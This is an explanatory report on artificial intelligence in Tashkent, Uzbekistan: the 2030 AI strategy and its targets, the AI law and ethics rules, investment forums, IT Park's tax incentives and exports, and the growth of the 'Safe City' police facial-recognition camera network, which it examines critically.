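# Artificial intelligence in Tashkent: IT Park, AI forums and the "Safe City" facial-recognition cameras

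## The national AI strategy to 2030 and the forums held in Tashkent

Tashkent is the capital and largest city of Uzbekistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia. Most of the country's new technology companies register there. The state promotes artificial intelligence (AI) as an export industry and a tool for public administration, and the police use AI facial recognition on the city's street cameras.

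Much Uzbek policy takes the form of presidential decrees and resolutions, which bind the ministries without a vote in parliament. A resolution typically sets targets, allocates money and names the official responsible for the result. The two most important ministries for AI are the Ministry of Digital Technologies, which plans and funds AI projects, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs, which runs the police and their camera platform. Both administration and policing extend to the mahalla, a neighbourhood with its own self-government body.

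Facial recognition covers two tasks. Face verification compares a face with one stored image to confirm a claimed identity, as when someone logs in to an app with "Face ID". Face identification compares a face with many stored images to find out who the person is. Police cameras are used for identification, and the person on camera need not cooperate or even know about it.

### Targets, money and a new AI centre

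In February 2021 the President of Uzbekistan (2021) approved a programme for introducing AI in 2021–2022, which included drafting a national strategy. The strategy followed on 14 October 2024, as an appendix to the President of Uzbekistan's *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This document is a resolution, numbered RP-358 (PQ-358 in Uzbek, PP-358 in Russian), though news reports often call it a decree.

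Resolution RP-358 sets four main national goals for 2030: $1.5 billion worth of AI-based software and services, AI in 10% of the services on Uzbekistan's public services portal, 10 AI research laboratories, and a place in the top 50 of the Government AI Readiness Index. The British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles the index to compare how prepared governments are to use AI. An annex to the strategy adds intermediate steps and further indicators, including the number of AI companies at IT Park Uzbekistan, the state-backed technology park.

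| National indicator | 2024 baseline | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software products and services ($ million) | 10 | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Portal services that use AI | none given | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI research laboratories | none given | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rank in the readiness index | 87 | 75 | 65 | 50 |
| AI companies resident in IT Park | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| AI projects in the economy and public sector | none given | 57 | 100 | 185 |

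On 24 November 2026, Sherzod Shermatov, the minister of digital technologies, told the lower house of parliament that Uzbekistan ranked 62nd of 195 countries in the index, according to the state news agency UzA's *Sunʼiy intellektni rivojlantirişda qanday çoralar körilmoqda?* (2026). That is already better than the schedule's target for 2028. However, the index gives credit for published strategies and policies, so a country can rise in the ranking before any of its services improve.

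Shermatov also counted 240 AI companies among IT Park residents, nearly five times the goal for 2030. The target was meant to take six years and was passed within two, so either the planners set it very low or the ministry now counts AI companies more generously. Those companies had provided services worth 895 billion soums, roughly $75 million. The national interim target for 2026 is $200 million, though it should also cover firms outside the park. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026), a summary of a briefing that President Shavkat Mirziyoyev received on 7 August, forecasts that sales by the park's AI companies alone will reach 2 trillion soums by the end of the year, more than double that total.

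Official counts of the country's AI laboratories differ. The August summary gives "more than 20", while Shermatov reported in November that three had opened at universities. UzA's *Raqamli texnologiyalar va sunʼiy intellekt* (2026) probably explains the difference, as it describes laboratories at 21 universities as still being set up. If so, three were working, half the number due by the end of 2026.

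Resolution RP-358 provides the Ministry of Digital Technologies with an interest-free loan of $50 million from the state's Reconstruction and Development Fund, for five years from January 2025, to pay for this. A commission under Prime Minister Abdulla Aripov must work out how to measure the social and economic effect of the projects the loan finances and ensure that the ministry chooses them openly and competitively. Shermatov is personally accountable for carrying out the resolution.

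The resolution also turned an existing research centre in the ministry into the Center for the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Digital Economy, which has rent-free premises in the Yashnobod district of Tashkent. State bodies and state-owned companies must open their databases to the Center on request, except for data that the law protects. Information systems and software that use AI "shall undergo expert evaluation by the Center". As worded, this clause would cover police software as well as tax chatbots, but it contains no criteria for the evaluation and no consequence for a system that fails.

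The centre's funding complicates its role as an evaluator. It may earn money from services, commercial projects and the sale of startup shares it received in exchange for technical infrastructure. It should eventually fund itself from its own income. The body that assesses AI systems could therefore hold stakes in the companies that build them, and the resolution has no rule separating the two roles.

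### Which deadlines the government met

The 2024–2026 action plan, Appendix 2 of the resolution, contains 21 tasks. Most are preparatory, such as reviewing existing laws, studying foreign experience, drafting a document and sending it to the Cabinet of Ministers. Only some of them leave public evidence that lets an outsider judge whether the work was done on time.

The plan set a deadline of April 2026 for buying a cluster of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI models run, and the resolution required the ministry to have it working by 1 May. It launched in July, two to three months late. According to the President of Uzbekistan's August summary, the supercomputer uses NVIDIA technology, sits in the state's Digital Government data centre and ranked 321st in the world by computing capacity. Users took up 90% of its capacity within a month. By then the state had put $24 million worth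 of computing equipment into operation, and officials proposed spending another $70 million to expand the cluster.

In November, Shermatov also reported a small cluster of 16 NVIDIA H200 cards for health care and an $8 million contract for servers for health and education projects. Members of parliament wanted more and, according to UzA, called for 192 graphics cards by the end of 2026 and a new cluster of more than seven exaflops (seven quintillion calculations a second) in 2027.

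Creating the database was harder. Ministries had until 1 May 2025 to hand over data, and the Ministry of Digital Technologies had until 1 September 2025 to combine it into one "big data" collection for AI projects and research. Appendix 3 lists 25 kinds of data, from soil composition and bus movements to CT scans and recordings of speech. It is unclear whether the ministry met the September deadline, but it seems unlikely. Eleven months later, the August briefing ended with an order to take an inventory of the ministries' data and make it complete, reliable and interoperable, which one would expect to happen before such a database was built. Shermatov did report one large dataset, a national corpus of Uzbek with 6.5 million documents and 6.1 billion words.

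The plan names six institutions, all in Tashkent, that should get AI laboratories in 2025–2026, including Tashkent University of Information Technologies and the National University of Uzbekistan. Three university laboratories were open in late November 2026, which left the ministry about five weeks to open the rest.

Training went faster, at least by the number of certificates. More than 1.6 million young people had earned one by November through a programme called "Five Million AI Leaders", and more than 3,000 civil servants had taken specialised courses by August. The government also selected 222 AI advisers for the khokims, the appointed heads of regions, districts and cities. Under the plan, Uzbekistan was also to take an active part in international AI bodies, and on 16 July 2026 it became one of 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed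 the year before. UzA's account of the minister's report gives no result for other tasks, such as bringing nine national AI standards into line with international ones by the end of 2026.

### Shoppers, pupils and Face ID

The strategy mentions biometrics, the recognition of people by bodily features, three times. Shops are to identify customers "with modern cameras", analyse their behaviour and monitor what they buy. Schools and other educational institutions are to use biometric identification to check attendance and keep pupils safe. Digital government is to use "biometric identification (Face-ID)" so that people can access public services remotely.

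The strategy's wording does not clearly distinguish between facial-recognition technologies that carry different risks. It calls logging in to a government portal by Face ID identification, but this is face verification, which the user starts and wants to succeed. A shop camera that works out who has walked in performs face identification on customers who have not asked for it. School attendance can work either way, depending on whether the pupil first presents a name or card or the camera searches the faces of the whole school. The strategy sets no separate conditions for any of the three uses, such as consent or a limit on how long a shop may keep the images. It contains only a general promise to improve the legal framework for collecting, storing and securing data.

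The measure on shop customers comes under a heading that covers transport, logistics, industry, services and public safety, but none of the measures there are for the police. The others concern weighing railway wagons, using robots in warehouses and monitoring production. Policing is also not among the resolution's priority sectors, which are banking, tax and customs, health care, agriculture and energy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs is named only in the list of data, as the supplier of vehicle records and of images and video of road accidents. The country's main AI policy document therefore sets no goals or limits for police facial recognition, which developed under a separate programme.

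The AI programme has since come to include public safety. Shermatov listed public safety and legal protection as a category among the more than 100 projects that the ministry had begun with money from the Reconstruction and Development Fund. The August briefing also included AI products for public security. Neither account explains what those systems do or whether they recognise faces.

### The AI law and the ethics rules

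The strategy promised a legal framework for AI, protection for personal data and ethical guidelines, all of which now exist in some form.

Law No. 1115 of 21 January 2026 regulates AI by amending older legislation, chiefly the law "On Informatization" and the code of administrative offences. Uzbekistan has not passed a separate AI act. The ministry's summary, Gov.uz's *Liability Established for the Illegal Processing of Personal Data Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the law's main provisions. The law defines AI in almost the same words as the strategy and forbids officials to rely solely on AI output when making legally significant decisions about human rights and freedoms. People who use AI to process or spread personal data unlawfully lose the equipment they used and pay a fine, which Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan tightens oversight of AI with penalties for data misuse* (2026) puts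 at 20.6 to 41.2 million soums (about $1,700 to $3,500).

The protection this gives against camera surveillance depends on the word "solely". The law requires human involvement, but an officer who glances at a camera match and approves it might well satisfy that requirement. The fine applies only to unlawful processing, so its effect on state cameras depends on what other laws already allow the police to collect. The sum is trivial for a large company, and losing the equipment may be the greater deterrent.

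The ethics rules arrived later than the government had announced but close to the action plan's timetable. In January 2025 Aripov said that Uzbekistan would adopt them that year, as Kun.uz's *Gov't to adopt ethical standards for AI* (2025) reported. The plan asked only for a draft by December 2025 and its submission to the Cabinet in January 2026. The ministry published a draft for public comment on 2 December and closed the consultation ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Technologies opened consultation on draft rules and principles*, which left people outside government little time to read it and respond.

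The Ministry of Justice registered the final version on 14 March 2026. UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Approves Ethical Standards for AI Use* lists legality, accountability, non-discrimination, transparency and data protection among its principles. The rules took effect on 17 June, and Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan introduces ethical guidelines for AI use* (2026) reported that every organisation and specialist working with AI must comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster also classes the rules as binding. It describes them as a ministerial order that adds duties for developers, implementers and users to those in Law No. 1115. This makes them stronger than the usual code of AI ethics and the guidelines the strategy had promised.

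Other legislation has favoured investment. EY's *Uzbekistan* (2026), a tax bulletin, names Resolution PP-320 of 30 October 2025, on support for AI projects, among the acts that announced some of the tax changes for 2026. In March 2026, parliament's amendments to the personal data law replaced the rule that all personal data of Uzbek citizens must stay on servers inside the country, as the law firm Vakhidov & Partners' *Amendments and Additions Introduced to the Law "On Personal Data"* explains.

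### Forums and investor meetings

The strategy lists "hosting international forums and conferences" among its measures for aligning Uzbek standards with international ones. It also proposes forums, seminars and hackathons to teach the public about AI. In practice, the large events of 2026 dealt mostly with investment.

The first was the fifth Tashkent International Investment Forum, the government's annual event for foreign investors. Mirziyoyev addressed it on 17 June, and UzA's *O‘zbekiston xalqaro raqamli texnologiyalar markazi tashkil etilmoqda* (2026) reports the part of his speech on green energy and AI. He quoted a forecast by unnamed foreign experts that AI would add at least $10 billion of value in Uzbekistan over five years. He offered investors tax breaks in Karakalpakstan, an autonomous republic in the far west of the country, some 800 kilometres from Tashkent. AI projects and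 data centres in a special zone there will pay no taxes or customs duties until 2040. The state will build the roads, power lines and water supply, and electricity will cost five cents a kilowatt-hour. UzA's report of this part of the speech does not mention any signed AI contracts, safety or surveillance.

Mirziyoyev also announced an international centre for digital technologies with its own legal regime, and legislation soon followed. In August the Senate, the upper house, considered a constitutional law for a centre called "Enterprise Uzbekistan", on IT Park's territory and under principles of English law. It had sent an earlier version back to the lower house. UzA's *Dunyoning eng yirik transmilliy IT* (2026) reports that, under the law, presidential decrees will determine the centre's boundaries, strategic management and senior appointments. UZ24's *Enterprise Uzbekistan* reports that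 the senators approved the revised text.

The Future Intelligence Forum on 23 September was a smaller, two-hour event within ICT Week Uzbekistan, the annual technology week that the Ministry of Digital Technologies holds with IT Park. Huawei, the Chinese maker of network and computing equipment, organised it together with the new AI centre and with support from the ministry. The choice of hosts is notable because the centre has the power to evaluate AI systems and Huawei sells them. Kun.uz's *Toshkentda Future Intelligence Forum 2026 boʻlib oʻtdi* (2026) lists speakers from Huawei, the AI centre, the state competition and consumer protection committee and the Chinese company Ant Digital Technologies, among others. Deputy minister Jamol Mahsudov opened the event and called membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization an important step. The programme covered regulation, infrastructure,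 training and practical uses. Kun.uz mentions no agreements and no discussion of surveillance, but its page carries advertising labels and reads like promotion, so it may have left out critical questions from the audience.

The largest sums were discussed on 3 December, when Mirziyoyev met investors and entrepreneurs from the digital sector. *Mirziyoyev Seeks $20 Billion for Uzbekistan's Tech Sector* (Jalolova, 2026) reports that companies including Saudi Arabia's Vision Invest, the telecoms group VEON and Russia's Yandex presented proposals worth $14 billion in total. The government is aiming for $20 billion of investment in digital technology and $5 billion a year in exports from the sector. The report mentions no signed contracts and no discussion of AI safety or surveillance.

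The $14 billion is therefore a sum of proposals, and it should be kept separate from two other figures from the same meeting. Data centre projects worth $3 billion are under way in Karakalpakstan, though Jalolova names none that is finished. The government also wants to attract $10 billion of projects by 2030 to a planned Nukus Data Park, a 600-hectare site near the republic's capital with access to one gigawatt of renewable power. By August, the state had $24 million of computing equipment running, less than a five-hundredth of what the companies proposed.

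If the plans hold, the country's biggest AI installations will be far from the capital, where the state has promised land and cheap power. The December announcements for Tashkent were mostly about research and training. New Uzbekistan University is setting up a $10 million Institute of AI Industry and Research with Seoul National University. The institute is to serve as a base for the laboratories at the 21 universities. Mirziyoyev also agreed to extend the data centre incentives to other regions, on condition that the centres use green technology and generate their own electricity.

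## What IT Park Uzbekistan offers and what it has produced

The government is counting on IT Park Uzbekistan to turn its AI plans into exports. The park is several years older than the AI strategy. Although it has office towers in Tashkent, it is mainly a tax regime that companies anywhere in the country can join.

### Residency as a legal status

The tax regime is based on the President of Uzbekistan's decree *On measures to radically improve conditions for the development* (30 June 2017). In its current wording, the decree creates a technology park on the principle of "exterritoriality", which means that residents may work anywhere in Uzbekistan. A resident company receives the benefits whether or not it rents space in the park.

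The organisation was created later, under the Cabinet of Ministers of Uzbekistan's resolution *On measures to create a technological park of software products* of 10 January 2019. The President of Uzbekistan said that November that the ministry then responsible for information technology, the predecessor of the Ministry of Digital Technologies, had set it up with the Indian state body for software parks. A directorate manages it. The first complex opened in July 2019 in Tashkent's Mirzo Ulugbek district, where there are now six office buildings of 20 to 25 storeys and a congress hall. In October 2025 Mirziyoyev started construction of a second phase, which will enlarge the site by half and add a data centre and an AI centre, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *The second phase of "IT-Park" project launched* (2025).

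To become an IT Park resident, a company must be a legal entity registered in Uzbekistan, work in one of the fields on a government list and have a sound business plan, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *Requirements for obtaining the status of a Technopark resident*. Residents must keep to that plan, report on their work, pass an audit every year and honour their contract with the park.

UzA's *Nega 105 ta korxonaning IT Park rezidentligi bekor qilindi?* (2026) reports that 943 companies across the country lost their IT Park residency between January and mid-September 2026, 433 of them registered in the city of Tashkent. The total is large for a park with about 4,100 residents. UzA attributes the removals to unmet obligations but does not break them down by cause, so it is unclear how many of the companies had simply stopped working.

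### Taxes, visas and subsidies

Under the 2017 decree, residents pay no taxes or social contributions until 1 January 2028. They can also import listed equipment and software free of customs duties if these are for their own use and not produced in Uzbekistan. Their employees pay a flat 7.5% income tax.

After that, the benefits depend on exports. Mirziyoyev signed Decree UP-157 on 14 October 2024, the day he approved the AI strategy. EY's *Decree on Additional Incentives to Support IT Park Residents* (2024) summarises the decree, which extends the benefits, apart from value-added tax, to 2040 for companies that earn more than half their income from exports. IT schools qualify if more than half their adult graduates find work with exporting residents within a year. Foreign founders of exporting companies pay 5% tax on their dividends. IT Park Uzbekistan's *A new stage of IT company support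 in Uzbekistan*, published a year later, says the export test starts in 2029 instead of 2028, perhaps because a newer presidential resolution postponed it.

The test will be hard for most residents. *IT Park Uzbekistan Named Asia-Pacific's Best Knowledge Zone* (Jalolova, 2026) cites ministry figures showing that only about 1,100 of them exported anything in October 2026. The other 3,000 or so would have to find foreign customers or lose their tax breaks.

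The government has already started to narrow the benefits. Since April 2026, payment companies, marketplaces and microfinance organisations have had no tax or customs breaks, even if they are residents, and the fees companies pay to the park have depended on their revenue and exports (IT Park Uzbekistan, 2026). On 3 December the government announced a further change, reported in UzA's *Kompaniyasini çekka va olis tumanlarda joylaştirgan "IT-Park" rezidentlari barça soliqlardan ozod etiladi* (2026). In Tashkent and the regional capitals, only exporters will get tax breaks. Companies in other towns and districts will keep their present benefits until 2030 whether they export or not, and those in remote districts will pay no taxes.

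Foreign investors, IT specialists and start-up founders can apply for an IT visa. It lasts up to three years, and holders need no work permit (Asia-Plus, *Uzbekistan's IT Park earns US$1 billion. What about Tajikistan?*). Since April 2025, directors and deputy directors of resident companies have also qualified, as have foreign lecturers with a doctorate or similar degree in information technology (IT Park Uzbekistan, *Unprecedented extension of benefits for IT exporters until 2040*).

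The "Zero Risk" programme subsidises the cost of opening an office. It began with free space in state buildings, and since late 2025 companies can also rent privately and claim back the rent for up to 12 months. In 2026 the programme became part of a World Bank project and was renamed Incentives. UzA's *O'zbekistonda IT kompaniyalarni qo'llab-quvvatlash dasturi yangilandi* (2026) gives the new terms. A company must create at least 10 jobs, down from 20, and gets back 10% to 15% of its payroll. The higher rate always applies to jobs for women and people with disabilities. The company can also receive up to seven square metres of office space per new employee, and equipment that it may later buy.

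Total support may not exceed $2,000 per new job or 3% of export revenue (IT Park Uzbekistan, 2026). Under the first limit, a company that hires 10 people could receive at most $20,000, so the tax exemption is probably worth far more to a profitable exporter. Under the December announcement, which still uses the old name, exporters in the regions get free space for three years instead of one. They can also borrow up to 1 billion soums (about $84,000) interest-free to equip workplaces.

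IT Park's "Local2Global" programme is meant for resident companies that sell mostly in Uzbekistan and will soon need exports to keep their benefits. IT Park also supports these companies through its offices in the United States, Germany, Japan, China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

### Residents and jobs

IT Park had 1,652 residents nationwide at the end of 2023, 3,200 in October 2025 and more than 4,100 in October 2026. Some of the early growth came from the war in Ukraine. *IT Park drives Uzbekistan's ambition to become Central Asia's next technology hub* (Aris, 2026) reports that after Russia's invasion, Uzbekistan sent 12 chartered planes to Minsk to bring software developers to Tashkent. The park's managers want 10,000 residents by 2030. To reach that by the end of 2030, the park would have to grow by about 118 residents a month, compared with about 75 a month over the past year.

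The number of residents with foreign capital rose from 426 at the end of 2023 to 1,095 in mid-2026, 349 of which worked outside Tashkent, according to IT Park Uzbekistan's *IT Park Members' Export Geography Reaches 102 Countries* (2026). By October there were more than 1,200.

Officials give different figures for Tashkent's share of new residents. UzA's December report puts growth at 60 to 70 residents a month, with 90% choosing Tashkent. But IT Park Uzbekistan counted 470 new residents in the autumn of 2025, 212 of them in the regions. The lower monthly figure seems to be net growth, after subtracting companies that lost their status. More than half of those companies were outside Tashkent, which would raise the capital's share of net growth, though probably not to 90%.

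Employment is a better guide than company registration to where the work happens, since a company can register in one place and hire in another. The National Statistics Committee's *Number of employees with Labour Book of IT Park participants* covers people with an official employment record.

| Employees of IT Park residents | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 15,614 | 23,132 | 35,093 | 46,070 | 51,991 |
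| Tashkent city | 13,806 | 20,021 | 27,848 | 35,891 | 40,633 |
| Tashkent's share | 88% | 87% | 79% | 78% | 78% |

Tashkent lost share to the regions until 2024, but its share has barely changed since. The new tax rules could widen the gap between where companies register and where their programmers work, because a company will be able to save money by registering in a remote district even if its programmers stay in the capital.

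By October, the ministry put total employment at more than 56,000. The park aims to create over 300,000 jobs by 2030, so with four years left it has reached less than a fifth of its goal.

### Exports and the $5 billion target

In his address of 26 December 2025, Mirziyoyev said that Uzbekistan's IT services exports had reached $1 billion that year for the first time, as Kun.uz reported. The National Statistics Committee put exports by IT Park residents at $728.4 million for the same year, according to UzDaily's *Exports from SEZ Enterprises Exceed 9 Trillion Soums*.

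Both figures can be right if the president meant the whole country and companies outside the park exported the other $272 million. But two months earlier, in a passage about IT Park residents, his office forecast that "services exports" would pass $1 billion, without making clear whether it meant only residents. If the forecast covered only residents, their exports fell short of it by more than a quarter. Neither the speech nor the forecast included a breakdown, so the president probably meant the whole country, but this isn't certain.

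The government wants exports to reach $5 billion a year by 2030. That would require growth of 38% a year for five years from a base of $1 billion in 2025, or 47% a year from the residents' $728.4 million.

Residents' exports grew 60% in 2025, but growth has slowed since. In the first quarter of 2026 they exported services worth $191.8 million, up $38.5 million or 25%, according to the National Statistics Committee's *Activities of special economic zones, small industrial zones, technoparks, clusters* (2026). Growth was faster in the second quarter, and the committee reports half-year exports of $392.5 million, 30% more than a year before. At 30% a year, $1 billion would grow to about $3.7 billion by 2030, and the residents' total to about $2.7 billion.

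These figures do not subtract the services that residents buy abroad. Those imports almost doubled, from $47.4 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $92.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. The park's trade surplus in services therefore fell slightly, from $105.9 million to $99.6 million, even though its exports grew by a quarter. Rising imports need not be a bad sign, as a growing software company may need more foreign cloud computing and licences, but the export target does not account for them.

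Most of the residents' business is still domestic. In the first half of 2026 they provided services worth 18.2 trillion soums, roughly $1.5 billion. That total appears to include exports. If so, foreign customers paid for only about a quarter of it.

North America took 54% of the exports. A year earlier, in the first seven months of 2025, its share was 45%, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Uzbekistan AI* (2026). IT Park's residents have become more dependent on this one market, although IT Park says they now sell to 102 countries, up from eight in 2017.

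### How much of this is AI

AI solutions make up 7% of the services that IT Park residents provide, and the government wants to raise this to at least 50%, according to UzA's *Sunʼiy intellekt yönalişida 5 milliard dollarlik loyihalar amalga oşiriladi* (2026). The 240 AI companies that the ministry counts are about 6% of all residents. Their reported sales were less than 5% of what all residents sold in the first half of 2026 alone, so the 7% probably includes AI work by other companies.

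The newcomers will be slow to change this. According to IT Park Uzbekistan, 76% of the residents that joined in the first half of 2026 provide IT services, 19% do outsourced business or research work, and 4% make games or designs. AI is not a separate category. Some of the IT services companies may well build AI products, but a company that only uses a chatbot to write code could also call its work AI. Until the government defines an AI service, it will be hard to tell whether a target of 50% has been met.

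Repli AI is a clearer example of an AI business. Its software answers customers and handles sales in Uzbek and Russian on Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant information supplied by the client business before replying. In March 2026 the company received $350,000 from Microsoft and $25,000 from Google in credits that can be spent only on cloud computing.

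Two other companies featured on IT Park Uzbekistan's news page, *Новости и обновления*, sell mainly to the United States. Shohruh Bekmirzaev founded Unitlab, an AI company with a team from Tashkent, and registered it in the US. Datatruck, whose developers are in Uzbekistan, uses AI to cut manual work for American haulage companies. This arrangement brings wages and some export revenue to Uzbekistan, but when the parent company is American, much of the profit and share value may end up in the US.

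The state is trying to produce more such companies. On 11 February 2026 Mirziyoyev signed Resolution PP-59, which sets out support for start-ups from the first idea to expansion abroad. Two weeks later he promised a total of 2 billion soums to the 40 best start-ups run by young people, or about $4,000 each. IT Park Ventures, the park's investment fund, invests between $10,000 and $1 million. The President AI Award, also new in 2026, combines training for start-ups with investment that depends on their business results.

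In July, after two months of training, selected teams entered a 10-week AI Incubator in Tashkent. Engineers, entrepreneurs and industry experts helped them improve their products, work out business models and prepare to enter the market. A fair test of the incubator would be how many of the teams have paying customers a year later.

Mirziyoyev said that start-ups in IT, financial technology and AI had attracted $270 million of foreign investment in 2025. The research company StartupBlink ranked Uzbekistan 79th in the world for start-ups in 2026 and Tashkent 229th among cities. But a United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) study published in February 2026, based on consultations with businesses, investors, officials and academics, found obstacles facing the sector. The Times of Central Asia summarises these as expensive computing, too few shared graphics processors, poor access to usable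 data and modest venture funding.

The state's new computing cluster filled up quickly, which suggests that computing power was scarce and still is. The ministries' databases were also still incomplete in August. The $270 million in funding covers financial technology as well as AI, and a few large deals could account for most of it.

Low demand at home may also limit local AI companies. Microsoft estimated that 7.2% of Uzbekistan's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17.8% worldwide. A company such as Repli AI, which starts with Uzbek- and Russian-speaking customers, therefore has a small market to learn from before it expands abroad.

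The UNDP study also found that Uzbek law does not yet recognise some standard contracts for investing in young companies, such as convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and SAFE agreements (under which an investor pays now for shares to be issued later). This gives founders who want foreign venture capital a good reason to register in the United States. Enterprise Uzbekistan, the planned centre under principles of English law, might give them an alternative at home, but the authorities are still finalising its rules and plan to launch it in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Enterprise Uzbekistan targets global tech firms with special regime* (2026).

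## Tashkent's "Safe City" camera network

Police facial recognition in Tashkent grew out of Safe City, a state programme that links cameras, data centres and police control rooms on one platform. The programme is seven years older than the AI strategy. The President of Uzbekistan's Resolution PP-3245 (2017) ordered the creation of a single system combining police databases, video surveillance, alarms, sensors and dispatch centres. One of the resolution's 16 clauses is secret, and the published ones do not mention facial recognition.

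The resolution gave the job to a centre in the ministry then responsible for information technology. The centre was to receive 10% of the fines for offences that Safe City detected, partly for salaries and bonuses. According to *Tracking the Digital Component of the BRI in Central Asia, Part One*, an analysis in China Brief from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, the government planned to equip Tashkent by 2019, the other districts and major cities by 2021 and the whole country by 2023.

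### The Chinese agreements of 2019

Mirziyoyev visited Huawei's research centre in Beijing in April 2019, and in June Uzbek officials and Chinese companies agreed to build Safe City together. According to The Diplomat's *Huawei’s Growing Presence in Central Asia’s Telecom Industry*, they formed a joint venture with an authorised capital of $2 million. The Uzbek state held 58%, and two Chinese companies, Costar Group and CITIC Guoan Information Technology, held 42%. Huawei was to be the main supplier.

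Sources differ on the project's funding. Yau Tsz Yan, a researcher at the OSCE Academy in Bishkek, wrote for Eurasianet that the Chinese investors had committed $300 million to the first stage and that the sum could grow to $1 billion. According to China Brief, they later raised the pledge to $1 billion, which was also meant to fund telemedicine and digital government. The Diplomat describes the $1 billion as a contract that Huawei won. None of the three documents any payment, and Yau's cautious account is probably the safest to rely on.

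It is also hard to establish what the Chinese companies delivered. The Diplomat wrote that it was "unclear" which steps of the project's roadmap the partners had carried out. None of these accounts supports the figure of 883 cameras sometimes linked to the deal.

By December 2023, 7,300 cameras were connected to the Tashkent police's control centre, according to the office of the President of Uzbekistan. Its account does not name the manufacturers or mention the joint venture, so Huawei's share of the equipment is unknown. At least some of the software was local, since young programmers from the state training project "One Million Programmers" developed the centre's "Kalkon" ("Shield") system.

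Yau criticised the government for not holding a tender or a public discussion. One Tashkent resident told Eurasianet that she did not want cameras all over her city, "like they have in China". Another thought facial recognition was useful for traffic police, airports and stations, but not for public places in general. Liu Jiaxing, the head of Huawei's office in Uzbekistan, defended the project on economic grounds, arguing that investors only go where the situation is stable.

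The evidence that footage might reach China is thin. A former Huawei employee in Kazakhstan told The Diplomat that Chinese companies could copy data over a private connection, and that one oil and gas project had to make a copy in China of every security camera image. Neither claim concerns Safe City in Tashkent.

Dependence on one supplier is a more ordinary risk. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 study by another Washington institute, identified 73 Huawei "Safe City" agreements in 52 countries and warned that high replacement costs could tie buyers to the company. It also found that a country's income predicted whether it bought the equipment about as well as its political freedom did. Governments may therefore choose Huawei partly because it is cheap.

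### Minibuses, metro stations and the 2022 plan

In October 2019, the Tashkent police gave their district departments minibuses with a 360-degree camera and facial recognition. Officers could identify a passer-by in a couple of minutes by checking the image against a database, according to Kun.uz's *Police of Tashkent now possess mini buses with face recognition technology*. By December, some metro stations were testing cameras that could recognise wanted people, according to Kun.uz's *Security cameras with face recognition function installed at metro stations in Tashkent*.

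In 2022 the Ministry of Internal Affairs proposed a much broader system. Kun.uz's *Tashkent to introduce face recognition system based on biometric data* describes how one of the ministry's cybersecurity specialists presented it to Tashkent's city council as a defence against crime, terrorism, unrest and infectious disease. Another specialist, Mukhsinjon Sultanov, explained the details at a Senate commission meeting, and Biometric Update's *Uzbekistan plans broad facial recognition deployment, social media photos in database* lists the seven functions he named. Official accounts since then confirm only one of these functions in full and another in part.

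| Function in the 2022 plan | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition | In operation |
| Crime detection | In operation, at least in part, through Kalkon |
| Profiling | Planned again in 2025, no reported launch |
| Psychological portraits of individuals | No reported launch, but emotion recognition planned from 2027 |
| Identifying organisers of mass riots | No reported launch |
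| Enforcing quarantine rules | No reported launch |
| Detecting fake images of faces | No reported launch |

The evidence for face recognition goes back to May 2022, when Mirziyoyev visited the ministry's Situational Analytical Center. According to the President of Uzbekistan's *President Instructs On Ensuring Public Safety* (2022), this national centre could search by number plate or face.

The lack of an announcement proves little about the riot function. Police have good reason not to advertise a tool for finding protest organisers. They also may not need a separate one, because software that can find a thief in a crowd can find a demonstrator just as well once their photograph is on the list.

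Sultanov said the system would form the psychological portraits "using social engineering", a term that usually means tricking people into revealing information. Biometric Update does not explain how a camera system would do this.

The plan also listed surveillance cameras, police body cameras, and photos and videos from social networks and mobile phones as sources of images. Only surveillance cameras clearly supply the system today. The Situational Analytical Center was collecting data from "the Internet" in 2022, which may have included social networks. Photos there often come with a name, unlike images from street cameras. It is unclear whether the phone images would come from residents' reports, phones the police had seized, or both.

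At the Senate meeting, the chamber's speaker called for consultations and said the public should know what the foreign investment was for.

On 30 April 2025, Mirziyoyev approved a concept for AI in police work that revived some of these ideas. According to Tashkent Times (2025), the concept provides for cameras that recognise suspicious people, vehicles and actions in real time, and for a system that predicts criminal behaviour by profiling people on camera. From 2027 the police are also to use autonomous drones and AI that recognises emotions. IT Park residents are to take part in start-up programmes for public safety, and the ministry is to provide the premises.

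### The network in 2026

On 27 January 2026 Mirziyoyev visited the security service of the Tashkent police. The President of Uzbekistan's *President reviews activities of Tashkent city Security Service* (2026) reports that Safe City had 42,750 "intelligent cameras", 13 data centres and a single electronic map. These figures probably cover the whole country, not only Tashkent, since the same account describes a nationwide rollout and the platform also includes cameras elsewhere, such as the 352 at the Imam Bukhari complex in Samarkand region, according to gov.uz's *An intelligent video surveillance system has been launched* (2026).

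The most recent figure that clearly refers to Tashkent is 7,300 cameras, from December 2023. The growth of the national network is also hard to measure. *President Briefed with Work Done in Sphere of Public Security* (President of Uzbekistan, 2024) mentions a national monitoring centre with just over 6,000 "smart" cameras in June 2024. That is fewer than the capital alone had connected six months earlier, so the two centres must have counted different things.

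An "intelligent" camera does not necessarily recognise faces. The models the president saw could rotate, read number plates or recognise faces, and his office did not say how many could do each. Uzbekistan's Ministry of Internal Affairs has installed 795 cameras with all three abilities in the eastern region of Andijan, according to its publication *The "Safe Digital Mahalla" concept will be implemented in Andijan*. Yet in September 2026 the news site Nuz.uz reported that AI analysis of street camera data in the city of Andijan and two nearby areas had not yet begun. This may refer to more advanced analysis, or the cameras may have been installed before the software was ready.

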